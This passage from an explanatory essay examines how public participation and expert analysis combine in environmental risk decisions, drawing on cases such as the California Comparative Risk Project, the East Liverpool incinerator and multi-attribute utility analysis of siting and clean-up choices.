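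Sunstein's argument is therefore good evidence against using the strength of public fear to measure probability, but much weaker evidence against letting the public say which features of a risk matter. Breyer's remedy went further than this evidence supports. He proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants, insulated from politics, who would move resources between programmes and make regulation more consistent. They would be choosing between harms to different people, and their scientific expertise would not equip them to make that choice.

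### How discussion can make a group more extreme

In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein collected evidence that discussion often strengthens people's first reactions rather than correcting them. When the members of a group already lean in one direction, they tend to end the discussion further in that direction. In one experiment he cited, French students who liked their president and distrusted Americans held both attitudes more strongly after group discussions.

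He gave two main explanations. First, if nine of twelve people think an incinerator is dangerous, the group will hear more arguments for that view than against it, and each member will learn reasons they had not thought of. Second, people want the others in the group to think well of them, so someone who considered herself fairly worried may discover that she is the least worried person in the room and adjust her position.

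Both explanations also apply to experts. Toxicologists who trained together and share a default assumption can reinforce one another's confidence in it. Excluding the public leaves this problem in place and may remove the people most likely to object. The group's makeup and how it is run matter more. Sunstein himself discussed deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material and talks in moderated groups. These groups did not become more extreme in the same predictable way.

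Unlike a deliberative poll, an open meeting about an incinerator mostly attracts people who already feel strongly. Sunstein's evidence gives an agency good reason not to treat the mood of such a meeting as the town's considered view. It is also a reason to collect estimates from each expert separately before the group discusses them.

### People who are not in the room

The people who lose most from a bad decision may never attend a meeting about it. Breyer gave the example of a case from his own court, in which one company disputed the $9.3 million final stage of a long cleanup at a New Hampshire waste dump. That stage would raise the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245. But no children played there because the site was a swamp, and nobody seemed likely to build on it.

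If another programme could save one life for every $1 million it spends, the money for the last stage of the clean-up would have saved nine people. Those nine do not know who they are, so they cannot organise or send a representative. A cost-benefit test still includes them, because it adds up the gains and losses from each option in money and uses the same value for a life saved in every programme. Sunstein recommended the test partly because it directs attention to effects that a public controversy can hide, including the new risks that a regulation may create.

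Some defenders of this approach add that wealth protects health. Econlib, an economics website, says that people in rich countries are healthier than people in poor ones, without exception. But a comparison between countries cannot show that a particular regulation causes deaths, and rich countries also tend to have stricter environmental rules.

Participatory processes also leave people out, as some of their supporters acknowledge. In the Society for Risk Analysis' *RISK newsletter* (2000), the society's president, Roger Kasperson, complained that the "stakeholders" in these processes were usually local activists or people with a material interest. People with diffuse interests, few resources or no confidence in politics stayed away, he said, as did those who did not yet know that the decision would affect them. He also warned that agencies could use participation to hand difficult issues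 to the public. He wanted a stronger commitment to democracy, with slower, more self-critical processes and independent evaluation.

Integrationists reply that a cost-benefit test does not protect absent people neutrally. Analysts usually discount future benefits, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At 3 per cent a year, a life saved in 50 years counts for about 1/4 of a life saved today, and at 7 per cent for about 1/29. For many years the White House budget office recommended that agencies use both rates. The choice between them changes the weight given to people 50 years from now, who cannot object, by a factor of almost seven.

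The National Academies committee was wary of turning every harm into a sum of money, and it pointed out that even a simple comparison can mislead. For example, agencies sometimes print a "risk ladder", which ranks hazards by how many people they kill each year. Even when every number is correct, a hazard can look large or small depending on which others the agency puts at the top and bottom.

One of the strongest arguments for separation is that it helps protect people who are absent from the debate. Participants in a meeting can easily forget the people whom the money could have saved elsewhere, and a written calculation makes that harder. The public can help choose the discount rate and decide whether deaths among children or poor people should count for more. Analysts should then apply those choices in the same way to every programme, including those that nobody is campaigning about.

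### The California Comparative Risk Project

A California project in the early 1990s tested several of these arguments. The state's environmental agency set out to rank California's environmental problems by risk, as four other states had done. According to the California Comparative Risk Project's *Toward the 21st Century* (1994), nearly 300 volunteers from industry, farming, universities, government, community groups and environmental organisations worked on the project for two and a half years.

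The agency's first plan kept most of the analysis separate. Three technical committees would independently rank threats to human health, ecosystems and social welfare. Three other committees would look at possible responses and their legal and economic limits. A two-day statewide meeting would then combine the rankings. According to the National Academies appendix, critics soon objected that the technical committees could not produce purely objective rankings. An estimate of risk to the whole population, for example, does not show whether a few communities bear most of it.

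The agency changed the design by adding an environmental justice committee, bringing in critics of conventional risk analysis and letting the committees influence one another while they worked. The technical committees adopted equity as one of their criteria for ranking effects on health and social welfare, but left out the new committee's proposal to consider how easily the state could prevent each kind of pollution. The final report included a critique of the risk-ranking model.

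The members of each technical committee agreed surprisingly closely on their rankings, given their varied backgrounds. Social welfare caused trouble, as the project had counted "peace of mind" among the things that pollution can damage. The citizens' advisory committee decided not to merge the three rankings into one list because it was short of time and saw technical problems in combining such different scales. Some people were also uncomfortable about putting "subjective" judgements into a technical ranking.

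In an election year, some trade organisations took their objections to the press and the governor's office. They said that California had invented a way of evaluating risk that played down science and took account of people's opinions, fears and anxieties. *Toward the 21st Century*, a web page from the state's environmental health hazard office (OEHHA), says that the environmental agency would use the report in its planning. According to the National Academies appendix, however, the state released the report but did not publicise the results or, apparently, use the rankings to set priorities. The committee elsewhere called this a rejection by the governor, although the appendix describes no formal decision by him. The committee feared that volunteers who had worked in good faith with their usual opponents would be reluctant to do so again.

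The state was more receptive to a review by specialists. A panel of 34 scientists spent a year examining how California assessed chemical risks and reported in October 1996. Two months later, Governor Pete Wilson issued an executive order to the agencies that did this work, according to OEHHA's *Summary Tables Describing the Status of Activities to Implement the Recommendations*. The panel had a narrower task, so the contrast does not prove that public participation caused the earlier project to fail, but it fits the claim that a report has more influence when opponents cannot easily call it unscientific.

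The charge was mostly mistaken. The participants in the appendix's account added kinds of harm to the list and asked who suffered them, and the case for excluding the public is weakest on those matters. None of them voted on how toxic a chemical was. Rubenson, an analyst at the research institute RAND, pointed out in *Cal/EPA Risk Study*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, that officials had always relied on "peace of mind" because the scientific estimates were so uncertain. Some communities were better than others at making their worries heard, so he thought it fairer to consider everyone's openly. He also thought that hazards that had not yet alarmed anyone, such as toxic chemicals in indoor air, could pose significant risks.

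Anxiety is a real harm that researchers can measure with surveys, but counting it in a risk ranking creates a problem that Breyer's argument helps explain. If a hazard ranks higher because people fear it, anyone who spreads a false alarm can raise its rank further. An agency can limit this by reporting anxiety separately from physical risk and checking whether accurate information reduces the anxiety. California's three separate rankings at least kept readers from mistaking distress for a probability of disease.

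The critics had a better case on one point. According to Rubenson's letter, the newspaper had reported that little data supported the project's finding that pollution "hot spots" disproportionately affected minority communities. Rubenson blamed the lack of data on the poor state of environmental research in general and did not think it showed that the finding was wrong. The participants were entitled to ask whether pollution fell more heavily on minority communities, but answering that question required measurements, which their commitment to fairness could not replace.

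## The case that tying participation to risk models narrows it

The defenders of separation feared that public debate would distort risk estimates. Some environmentalists and scholars of science policy worried instead that the estimates would dominate the debate. An agency that invites people to help characterize the risk of an incinerator has already made the size of that risk the main question. Residents can ask it to study more pollutants, routes of exposure and kinds of illness, and the agency may agree to every request. But the residents may have come to ask whether anyone needs the incinerator, or whether the factories that supply it could produce less waste. A low risk estimate does not answer those questions, though officials may treat it as if it did.

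### Raffensperger's critique and Stern's reply

Carolyn Raffensperger, of the Science and Environmental Health Network, made this argument in 1998. She admired the 1996 report but objected that it had not compared risk assessment with other ways of making decisions. She thought risk assessment was useful for deciding which polluted sites to clean up first, but a poor way to decide whether to introduce a new chemical or technology.

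Raffensperger preferred two other approaches. Alternatives assessment compares the possible ways of meeting a goal, including doing nothing, much as federal law requires in an environmental impact statement. Her version of the precautionary principle is to act when serious harm is likely but the science is still uncertain. Some supporters would also make companies show that their products are safe, instead of making the public prove them harmful. She accepted that this would restrict some harmless chemicals because it would also miss fewer dangerous ones.

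Her main example was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), because no risk assessment could have predicted what they would do to the ozone layer. But her own methods might not have done better. CFCs replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, so a comparison of alternatives at the time might well have favoured them.

She also argued that public involvement improves the science. She cited an experiment in which seven groups of researchers predicted the results of rodent cancer tests on 44 chemicals. The most accurate group used expert judgement and all the available information, and she inferred that citizens' observations would improve such judgements. The experiment supports using many kinds of evidence, but it did not test whether observations from the public help.

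Paul Stern, who co-edited the 1996 report, replied that its subject was how to inform decisions, not how to improve quantitative risk assessment. He acknowledged that the study began in the language of risk assessment but said the committee soon broadened it. The committee criticized proposals to make risk or cost-benefit analysis the main basis for controversial choices, and argued that participation improves knowledge as well as policy. Stern added that analysts can in principle assess any unwanted outcome, but that problems arise when they leave out outcomes they cannot quantify and then treat those risks as zero.

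Stern agreed with Raffensperger that agencies should look harder at their decision rules, which determine what to do with the evidence. Suppose a food additive causes cancer in rats, and analysts put the risk to consumers at 1 in 10 million. A rule that allows any risk below 1 in a million would permit the additive. Stern described a stricter version that leaves a margin for error by limiting the estimated risk to 1 in 100 million, which would require a tenfold cut in exposure. Another rule bans any food additive that causes cancer in animals, whatever the estimated risk to consumers. A rule based on alternatives would require the agency to find out whether a safer additive would do the same job.

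Stern wanted scientists and the public to examine these rules together in a separate exercise. His reply shows that the committee's view was broader than Raffensperger had suggested, but it does not fully answer her objection. People who discuss a single additive or incinerator usually must work within a rule that Congress or the agency has already chosen, and may have no power to replace it with a comparison of alternatives.

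### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, argued more generally that a focus on risk can mislead because a risk calculation needs a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each, and either may be missing. *Empowering Designs* (Stirling, Leach and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes four conditions according to which of these, if any, are missing.

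| Condition | Outcomes | Probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Well defined | Well founded | Road accidents |
| Uncertainty | Well defined | No firm basis | Cancer from very low doses of dioxin |
| Ambiguity | People disagree about what matters or how to describe it | May be well founded | What counts as harm from genetically modified crops |
| Ignorance | Partly unknown | No firm basis | CFCs before anyone suspected an effect on ozone |

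A real problem usually involves several of these conditions at once, and people may disagree about which one dominates.

Under uncertainty, equally competent experts may give very different probabilities. If one puts the chance of a leak at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 2,000, which neither believes. Stirling would report both estimates with the assumptions behind them. He pointed to 63 studies that estimated the monetary cost of health and environmental damage from different ways of generating electricity. Many gave little or no range of error, yet their results differed by several orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the power systems, so it overstates how far the analysts disagreed, but it is still good evidence that the range in a single study can be much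 too narrow.

Ambiguity is a different problem because better probabilities do not remove it. Stirling and colleagues appealed here to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Majority voting, for example, can go round in a circle. Suppose a town has three equal groups:

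- Group A prefers an incinerator to a landfill, and a landfill to producing less waste.
- Group B prefers a landfill to producing less waste, and producing less waste to an incinerator.
- Group C prefers producing less waste to an incinerator, and an incinerator to a landfill.

Suppose a town has three groups. Two prefer an incinerator to a landfill, two prefer a landfill to producing less waste, and two prefer producing less waste to an incinerator. The town has no overall favourite. Arrow's theorem is a good reason to be suspicious when an analyst claims to have found the one option that science supports. But it applies to citizens' meetings as much as to experts, so it does not show that deliberation would do better. It also uses only the order of people's preferences. Cost-benefit analysts try to measure how strong those preferences are as well, though that also requires value judgements.

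Where there is ignorance, Stirling recommends consulting more widely, because someone outside the official assessment may have noticed a danger it missed. Stirling (2012) wrote in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that this happened with ozone depletion, brain diseases such as BSE, and hormone-disrupting chemicals.

The warnings in these cases proved right, but others have not. *Empowering Designs* also discussed British parents who feared that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. Some of them argued that the statistics could miss a small group of vulnerable children. It was reasonable to ask researchers to check this, but very large later studies found no link, even among children with other risk factors for autism. Asking more people about possible dangers therefore helps only if someone tests their answers.

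### Opening up and closing down

An appraisal can also close down a debate by making a single recommendation, or open it up by reporting several defensible courses of action and explaining which assumptions or values would favour each. Stirling's *Opening up or closing down* argues that this distinction applies to both expert analysis and public participation. Experts can publish a range of answers, while a citizens' panel may be under pressure to agree on one.

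A 2001 citizens' jury in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh did some of both. The state government planned to make farming more commercial, with genetically modified crops as an important part of the plan. The organizers deliberately chose jurors from groups that had no voice in the plan, according to Stirling and colleagues, some of whom took part in the later debate about the jury's methods. The 19 jurors, most of them women, considered several possible futures for farming, questioned 13 witnesses and rejected the plan.

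Officials complained that the organizers had rigged the process. The choice of jurors was defensible as a way to hear people whom the government had ignored, but the verdict cannot represent the views of the state's farmers as a whole. Stirling and colleagues thought the jury should have set out the different arguments instead of aiming for a single verdict. Chilvers (2008) reported a related concern from British specialists in participation, who warned against a "technocracy of participation" that leaves too little room for difference and conflict.

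A minister who receives five defensible answers still has to choose one. Stirling answered this objection with the example of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets a single interest rate but publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons. The example shows that officials can act on divided advice, but it is less clear that broader debate changes what they do. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) wrote that efforts to widen participation in science had brought some successes but had often struggled to make science and technology more responsible or fair.

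### The incinerator at East Liverpool

The East Liverpool incinerator is a good test of these criticisms because its risk studies became much broader and still did not address the main objections of many opponents. Schannauer, who had represented the city of Pittsburgh in litigation against the permit, traced the plant's history in *Science and Policy in Risk Assessments* (1999). The plant stands 320 feet from the nearest home, in a poor neighbourhood with many minority residents. An elementary school with 400 pupils is 1,100 feet away, on a bluff level with the top of the chimney. The surrounding hills often trap air in the valley.

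Federal and state agencies issued the permits in 1983 and 1984. About three months after the last permit, an Ohio law took effect that generally barred such plants within 2,000 feet of a home or school. The EPA decided to assess the risk only in the summer of 1992, largely because of fierce local opposition.

The first study covered only pollutants that people would inhale. A fuller one added pollutants in food, emissions measurements, some local weather data and information about who lived nearby. Outside reviewers persuaded the EPA to examine accidents and damage to wildlife as well. The final report, in May 1997, concluded that the cancer risk was acceptable and that no other health effects were expected.

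The EPA's risk assessment left out some concerns that such an assessment could have addressed. According to the National Academies appendix, Rick Hind of Greenpeace asked at a review meeting in December 1993 how the EPA would allow for pollutants already present in the bodies of the plant's African American neighbours. Marilyn Parkes, a resident, wanted it to consider the plant's emissions together with those of other local industry. But the EPA left existing exposures out of its calculation, according to Schannauer. In its 1998 draft guidance, the agency said it did not usually evaluate combined risks from several sources when deciding on permits.

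The city's health board challenged the evidence itself when it asked for local measurements. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz had argued in 1993 that when facts are uncertain and the stakes are high, outsiders with a stake in the decision should have a recognized role alongside scientists in judging the quality of the evidence. They called this group an "extended peer community". Their proposal goes further than consulting the public about values. The health board could see that the model relied on few local measurements without understanding every equation, although that alone could not show whether the estimate was too high or too low.

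No study of this one plant's risk could have answered people who opposed all incineration. Halstead Harrison, one of the EPA's outside reviewers, raised a different objection in 1997. He wrote that the assessment distracted from the simpler point that nobody should have allowed the plant on a flood plain beside a school. The reviewers' task did not include judging the plant's location, because the EPA treated that as a matter of risk management.

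By the time the studies began, the company had also paid for the plant. Economists advise people to ignore money they cannot recover, but the spending still changed the choice. Suppose that a plant costs $100 million to build, will earn $130 million more than it costs to run, and will do $60 million worth of harm to its neighbours. Before construction, the net result is

130 − 100 − 60 = −$30 million,

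so an official should refuse it. Once the plant exists, the net result of running it is

130 − 60 = $70 million.

The same official, with the same evidence of harm, now has reason to approve it.

Residents had other reasons to doubt that the studies would matter. The EPA had set no formal limit on acceptable risk, so nobody could say in advance what result would close the plant. When the incinerator failed part of its test burn in March 1993, the agency let it keep operating. These facts make the residents' suspicion understandable, though they don't prove that the scientists slanted their estimates.

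Supporters of incineration could partly explain the timing. Analysts need data from a working plant to estimate its emissions accurately, and those data did not exist in 1983, although anyone could have measured the distance to the school on a map.

### When problem formulation is not enough

Stern's side can reply that the 1996 committee intended problem formulation to prevent such cases. The committee complained that nobody had fully compared Yucca Mountain with surface storage, a comparison close to what Raffensperger wanted.

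This reply works if participants can raise the question early and the agency can act on the answer. For example, the drinking-water negotiators got around part of the legal limit on their by-products rule by proposing a second rule, on surface water. They could do this because the EPA was responsible for both.

In East Liverpool, the agency could refuse the permit or attach conditions to it, but a decision about one plant could not determine how much hazardous waste the country produced or how that waste was disposed of. Better problem formulation in 1983 might have led to a site away from the school, but settling the dispute over incineration required a national decision. In 1994 the EPA adopted a national strategy on burning hazardous waste that also covered ways to produce less of it, but by then the plant was running.

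There are also good reasons not to reopen national policy at every site. If each town can refuse an incinerator because industry ought to produce less waste, the existing waste still has to go somewhere, and it may end up in the town least able to object.

An agency with limited powers can at least tell people before the first meeting which options it can choose. It can send the remaining questions to a body with the authority to decide them and ask for a public answer. If no such body will consider the alternatives, letting participants redefine the problem gives them no influence over it, and the agency should describe the meeting as a consultation on the conditions of a permit.

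## Formal methods that combine expert estimates with participants' values

People who know which options an agency can choose may still disagree about the evidence and about what matters most. Decision analysts, who study how to make choices systematically, propose that experts estimate the effects of each option and participants decide how much each effect matters to them. A calculation then shows which option follows from those estimates and values.

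The calculation can cover more than deaths and illnesses. In *Public Participation in Hazard Management*, Renn, Webler and Johnson write that the public's concerns include long-term effects, unfair siting, lack of personal control and the speed at which a technology spreads. Decision analysts can make each of these a separate criterion, provided someone can say how well each option does on it.

### Multi-attribute utility analysis

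The usual method is multi-attribute utility analysis. Participants list the criteria by which they would judge the options, and an analyst arranges these in a "value tree", with broad aims such as health at the top and specific measures such as the number of illnesses at the bottom. Experts score each option on each criterion, for example from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. Each participant then divides a total weight of 1 among the criteria. The overall value of option a is

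V(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a),

where vᵢ(a) is the option's score on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The symbol Σ means that the analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a town must clean up polluted land. Option A, digging up the soil, protects health well but is expensive, so it scores 0.9 on health and 0.2 on cost. Option B, covering the soil, scores 0.5 on health and 0.8 on cost. Nearby residents give health a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3, while the town council gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

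| | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.69 | (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.59 | A |
| Council | (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.48 | (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.68 | B |

Both sides accept every score, so they disagree only about the weights. If w is the weight on health, the two options are equally good when

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w),

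which gives w = 0.6. Anyone who gives health more weight than that prefers A, and anyone who gives it less prefers B.

If new measurements lead the experts to cut A's health score to 0.7, the turning point rises to 0.75, and the residents also prefer B, by 0.59 to 0.55. The new evidence changes which option they prefer, even though their values stay the same.

The same arithmetic shows which further studies could change either group's choice. The residents prefer A only if its health score is above about 0.76, so a study that might find a lower score could change their choice. No study of A's health effects could change the council's choice, because A would need a health score of 1.4 on a scale that stops at 1. The council would switch only if A turned out to be much cheaper, with a cost score above 0.53. This is a simple form of the value-of-information analysis that the National Academies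 committee recommended.

An analyst could also average the two health weights to get 0.55, which would put B ahead by 0.635 to 0.585 but hide the residents' disagreement. According to the National Academies appendix, the technique is meant to clarify positions, not to force a consensus through averages. French (2018) notes that people within an organisation generally agree broadly on values and objectives. Parties to a public dispute often do not, which is a good reason to calculate a separate ranking for each. Separate rankings also partly address Stirling's complaint that appraisals close down debate.

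### The Florida power plant

In the late 1980s the Florida Power Corporation used the method to find a site for a 3,000-megawatt coal-fired power plant. It wanted to avoid the usual practice of choosing a site, announcing it and then defending it. According to the National Academies appendix, the company asked two groups to judge the sites. One was made up of its own managers and staff. The other was an advisory group of eight prominent people in Florida, including officials, academics, an environmental lawyer and representatives of environmental and business groups.

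The search covered all of Florida and the southern parts of Georgia and Alabama. Company staff and consultants first ruled out unsuitable land, which left 172 areas. The consultants then helped each group choose its criteria and divide roughly 100 points among them. After seeing the advisers' weights and reasons, the company group revised its own. These are five of the nine criteria:

| Criterion | Company at first | Advisers | Company after revision |
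|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of wetlands | 54 | 15 | 14 |
| Surface water quality | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Nearness to land already disturbed | Not used | 19 | 11 |
| Effect on the county's tax base | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Nearness to urban areas | 6 | 0 | 11 |

The company had originally given wetlands more weight than everything else together. A site that was perfect in every other respect but ruined a wetland would have received 47 per cent of the possible points under the original weights and 86 per cent after the revision. The advisory group, which included environmentalists, persuaded the company to give wetlands less weight because the advisers had spread their points over several kinds of environmental damage.

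The advisers also added the criterion about disturbed land. The company's criteria favoured places far from people, and the advisers feared that a plant in such a place would encourage sprawl. They preferred land that people had already damaged, close enough to a settlement for the workers to live there. Together, the criteria favoured remote places with little natural beauty, and the company eventually chose such a site.

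The consultants ranked the 172 areas twice, once with the advisers' weights and once with the company's. They selected 59 areas from the advisers' ranking and 57 from the company's. Since 55 were on both lists, 61 went forward. Later rounds used more detailed data and reduced these to 21 and then to 6, from which the groups chose one preferred site and two alternates. The process saved money because nobody collected detailed data on unpromising areas. It also built trust among the advisers, who had initially suspected that their views would make no difference.

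When the National Academies committee wrote in 1996, licensing was going ahead without opposition. That is a good result for a large coal plant, but the advisers, well-known figures who had agreed to attend all-day meetings for a year, may not have spoken for people living near the site. To save time, they started from a list of criteria drafted by the consultants and company staff. The groups were choosing where to build a coal plant, so the method did not address whether Florida needed one. The committee thought that agencies could take ideas from the case, but that companies and agencies had not used the approach often enough for the committee to recommend it confidently.

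### Using the rankings to start a discussion

George Apostolakis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his student Susan Pickett designed a version of the method for the process the 1996 committee proposed. Pickett (1997) wrote her master's thesis on combining risk assessments with stakeholders' values to rank clean-up options, then using the results to plan a discussion aimed at consensus. The two published their study in 1998, and Apostolakis (2007) later taught it as a case in *Decision Analysis in Practice*.

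The site was a 1.9-acre landfill that had received solvents, acids, laboratory rubbish and toxic industrial compounds called PCBs between 1962 and 1981. The water table was 480 feet down, and the nearest drinking-water well was four miles away. Six stakeholders compared six ways of cleaning up the site. Their criteria covered human health and safety, the environment, cost over the project's life, and social, cultural and programme-related effects.

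In the procedure that Apostolakis taught, participants remove any unacceptable option before they score the rest. Without this step, a very cheap option could win despite a serious danger to workers, because adding the scores lets a good score on one criterion make up for a terrible score on another. A tolerability limit, which sets the highest probability of a stated harm that people will accept, would exclude such an option.

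The participants set their weights by comparing criteria two at a time, on a scale from 1 for equally important to 9 for absolutely more important. People's answers often conflict. In one of Apostolakis's examples, someone judges a good result to be three times as valuable as a moderate one, and a moderate result three times as valuable as a bad one. A good result should then be nine times as valuable as a bad one, but the person puts it at six. Analysts measure such conflicts with the index

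CI = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1),

where n is the number of items compared. The number λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of answers, equals n when all the answers fit together. Here n is 3 and λ is about 3.02, so the index is about 0.01. If the index exceeds 0.2, the analyst points out the conflicts, and the participant always approves the final weights.

The calculation gave each stakeholder a separate set of scores for options A to F:

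| Option | Stakeholder 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.094 |
| B | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.154 | 0.159 | 0.172 | 0.205 |
| C | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.177 | 0.155 | 0.128 | 0.216 |
| D | 0.082 | 0.120 | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.115 | 0.183 |
| E | 0.107 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.114 | 0.185 | 0.223 |
| F | 0.089 | 0.128 | 0.181 | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.258 |

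Scores are comparable only within a column, because each stakeholder used different weights. Option F came first for four stakeholders and E for the other two. Option A was worst for five of the six, so the group could drop it without much argument. Stakeholder 3's scores for F, D and C are so close that F's lead means little.

Apostolakis and Pickett used the rankings as a basis for deliberation rather than treating F as the winner. Each stakeholder received the results and the main reasons for them in advance, and the analysts drafted proposals for the group to discuss. After discussing the detailed results at length, the stakeholders invented new clean-up options and included them in their recommendations. The town in the earlier example could do the same. If someone found a method that scored 0.8 on health and 0.7 on cost, its value would be 0.77 to the residents and 0.74 to the council,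 so both would prefer it to A and B. The clean-up study covered one site and six people, too few to show how often groups find such a solution. A related framework in *Application of risk assessment and decision analysis* (Bonano and Apostolakis, 2000) also uses rankings this way.

The calculation can also show that a disagreement does not affect the choice. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico needed a place to store waste from its clean-up projects. Merkhofer, Conway and Anderson's *Multiattribute Utility Analysis as a Framework for Public Participation* describes how about 20 people, including regulators, laboratory staff and members of the public, compared five sites over two one-day meetings. Specialists and outsiders each rated the sites and set their own weights. The analysts kept the ratings and weights separate so they could trace any difference in the rankings to a technical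 judgement or to a value.

One participant expected a large difference. He thought the specialists gave too little weight to the distance between the waste and people's homes, and he called his own weights "less arrogant". But the same site came first or joint first however the analysts combined the specialists' and outsiders' judgements, and the participants chose it unanimously. This fits the argument in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* that a model can help a group agree on what to do even when its members disagree about many of the inputs. Merkhofer and colleagues acknowledged that the rankings' insensitivity to the weights had helped. The case is therefore little evidence about disputes like the one between the residents and the council, where the weights determine the choice.

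### Who should set the weights

People who know how the calculation works can manipulate it. For example, a company that prefers a cheap option can claim to care about almost nothing but cost. For this reason, Renn, Webler and colleagues (1993), in *Public participation in decision making*, did not let organised interests set the weights or score the options. Their procedure, which Peter Dienel developed in the 1970s and Ortwin Renn later modified, gives different tasks to interest groups, experts and randomly chosen citizens.

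The interest groups supply the criteria. Researchers interview each group, draw up its value tree and correct it until the group is satisfied. They then combine the trees into one large tree. A group cannot veto another group's criterion, but it can assign a weight of zero to any criterion it considers irrelevant.

Experts then estimate how each option would perform on each criterion, in a procedure called a Group Delphi. They divide into groups of three or four, and each group fills in the same questionnaire. The groups whose answers are furthest from the median defend them to the other experts. The experts then form new groups and answer again, until their positions stop changing. They do not have to agree on a single figure, so the result is a range of defensible estimates with reasons for the differences.

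Finally, the citizens meet in panels of about 25 for several days to study the options and set the weights. They may add criteria but not delete any. The researchers then calculate which option each person's weights favour. If a citizen prefers a different option, the researchers ask them to look for a reason, such as a value missing from the tree. The citizens do not have to accept the calculated result, and the recommendation is based on their overall judgement.

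The largest trial began in 1982, when the West German research ministry wanted to know which of four national energy policies informed citizens would prefer. Thirteen interest groups supplied 141 criteria, about 30 experts estimated the effects, and 24 panels in seven communities each met for four days. The panels unanimously rejected the policy with the highest energy supply and favoured conservation. They considered nuclear power undesirable but necessary for some time. They also wanted stricter environmental rules for fossil fuels, even if energy became more expensive.

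Only 20 per cent of the people invited took part, and hardly any of them were self-employed, although the panels matched the population fairly well in age, sex and education. The project's scientific advisers valued the work with interest groups and experts, but disagreed about how much authority a national recommendation from the panels should have, since the citizens were not accountable for the results.

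In a smaller trial in New Jersey in 1988 and 1989, the state's environmental department asked citizens to help write the conditions for spreading sewage sludge on a university research farm. Landowners next to the farm rejected the whole project. The citizens decided to meet without the researchers and recommended against the project, and the university withdrew it. The citizens' value tree showed that they were more concerned about their farming community becoming known as a waste dump and about pollutants remaining in farmland than about smell, traffic and groundwater, which the experts had expected to worry them.

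Renn and colleagues concluded that their panels were poorly suited to yes-or-no decisions and to cases where one group would bear most of the harm, because randomly chosen citizens could not legitimately bargain for that group. The panels are therefore poorly suited to many of the disputes in which agencies most need help, including the one over the East Liverpool incinerator. Interest groups were the main opponents of the procedure because it meant giving up influence.

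### The criticism of unstructured public input

*Acceptable Input* (Gregory, Fischhoff and McDaniels, 2005) argues that an open hearing, where people say what they think without formal methods to help them, is too demanding for participants. A deliberative process is legitimate only if participants can understand the issues and then form and express their own positions, and both tasks are intellectually and emotionally difficult. The paper recommends using formal analysis to pick out the most relevant information, and communication methods based on research into how people make decisions.

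Robin Gregory later took this criticism further in *The Troubling Logic of Inclusivity in Environmental Consultations* (2017), which objected to consultations that collect short statements from hundreds or thousands of people. A fisherman with ten minutes to speak will talk about fish, although he also cares about jobs, so the hearing makes people seem more opposed than they are. The agency also collects more concerns than it can use. One study of fracking listed 264 risks. Officials still have to decide which concerns matter most, and if participants have not weighed them, officials will apply their own values. During hearings on Canada's Northern Gateway pipeline, citizens waited for months while officials prepared 209 recommendations in private.

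Gregory relied mainly on examples, and he acknowledged that many consultations combine large meetings with smaller groups. His argument against treating the number of speakers as a measure of influence is still strong. An open hearing can reveal a concern that a small group would miss, so an agency may need both.

Gregory also cited research suggesting that people often form their values on unfamiliar questions while answering them, and that how they are asked affects their answers. This supports his case for careful help, but it also complicates the decision analysts' division of labour, because if residents have no fixed weight for health before the analyst asks, the analyst has some influence over the weight they give.

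An experiment cited by the National Academies committee shows how strong such influence can be, although it tested estimates of fact rather than value weights. Researchers asked two groups to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. They told one group that accidental electrocution kills 1,000 people a year and the other that road accidents kill 50,000. The group given the larger number made higher estimates for every other cause. Analysts can reduce this problem by asking for weights in several ways and showing participants where their answers differ.

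### Values inside the calculation

The 1996 committee's caution about reducing every harm to a single number also applied to these techniques. The committee credited them with making analysts pay attention to several kinds of harm and prompting careful discussion of the trade-offs. But besides the weights, the techniques contain other value choices that are harder to see.

The range of a scale can hide a value judgment. Suppose that the health scale covers 100 illnesses, the cost scale covers $30 million, and the residents again give health 0.7 and cost 0.3. Preventing one illness is then worth 0.7 ÷ 100 = 0.007, and saving $1 million is worth 0.3 ÷ 30 = 0.01, so the residents are treating one illness as equal to $700,000. If an analyst extends the cost scale to $60 million and leaves the weights alone, the figure becomes $1.4 million, even though nobody has expressed a different view about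 illness. Merkhofer and colleagues therefore used a method that ties each weight to the range of its scale.

The choice of measure can have a similar effect. The Sandia group measured risks to public health by the distance to the nearest community. Analysts drew up the scale between the two meetings, and in their example each extra mile between two and six counted equally. Someone might reasonably think that moving the waste from two miles away to three matters much more than from five to six. The group accepted the scale, but its members could easily have mistaken this value judgment for a technical detail.

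The structure of the value tree also affects how much weight a risk receives. In the landfill case, some stakeholders put long-term risks to the public under "environment". Suppose someone gives health a weight of 0.4 and the environment 0.2, and long-term risks get half the weight of whichever branch they are on. Those risks would receive a weight of 0.2 under health but only 0.1 under environment.

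Leaving a harm out of the tree gives it a weight of zero, the problem Stern pointed out in his reply to Raffensperger. Some concerns also fit badly into any sum. For example, a person may believe that nobody should face a risk without consenting to it, and that no cost is low enough to make up for a lack of consent.

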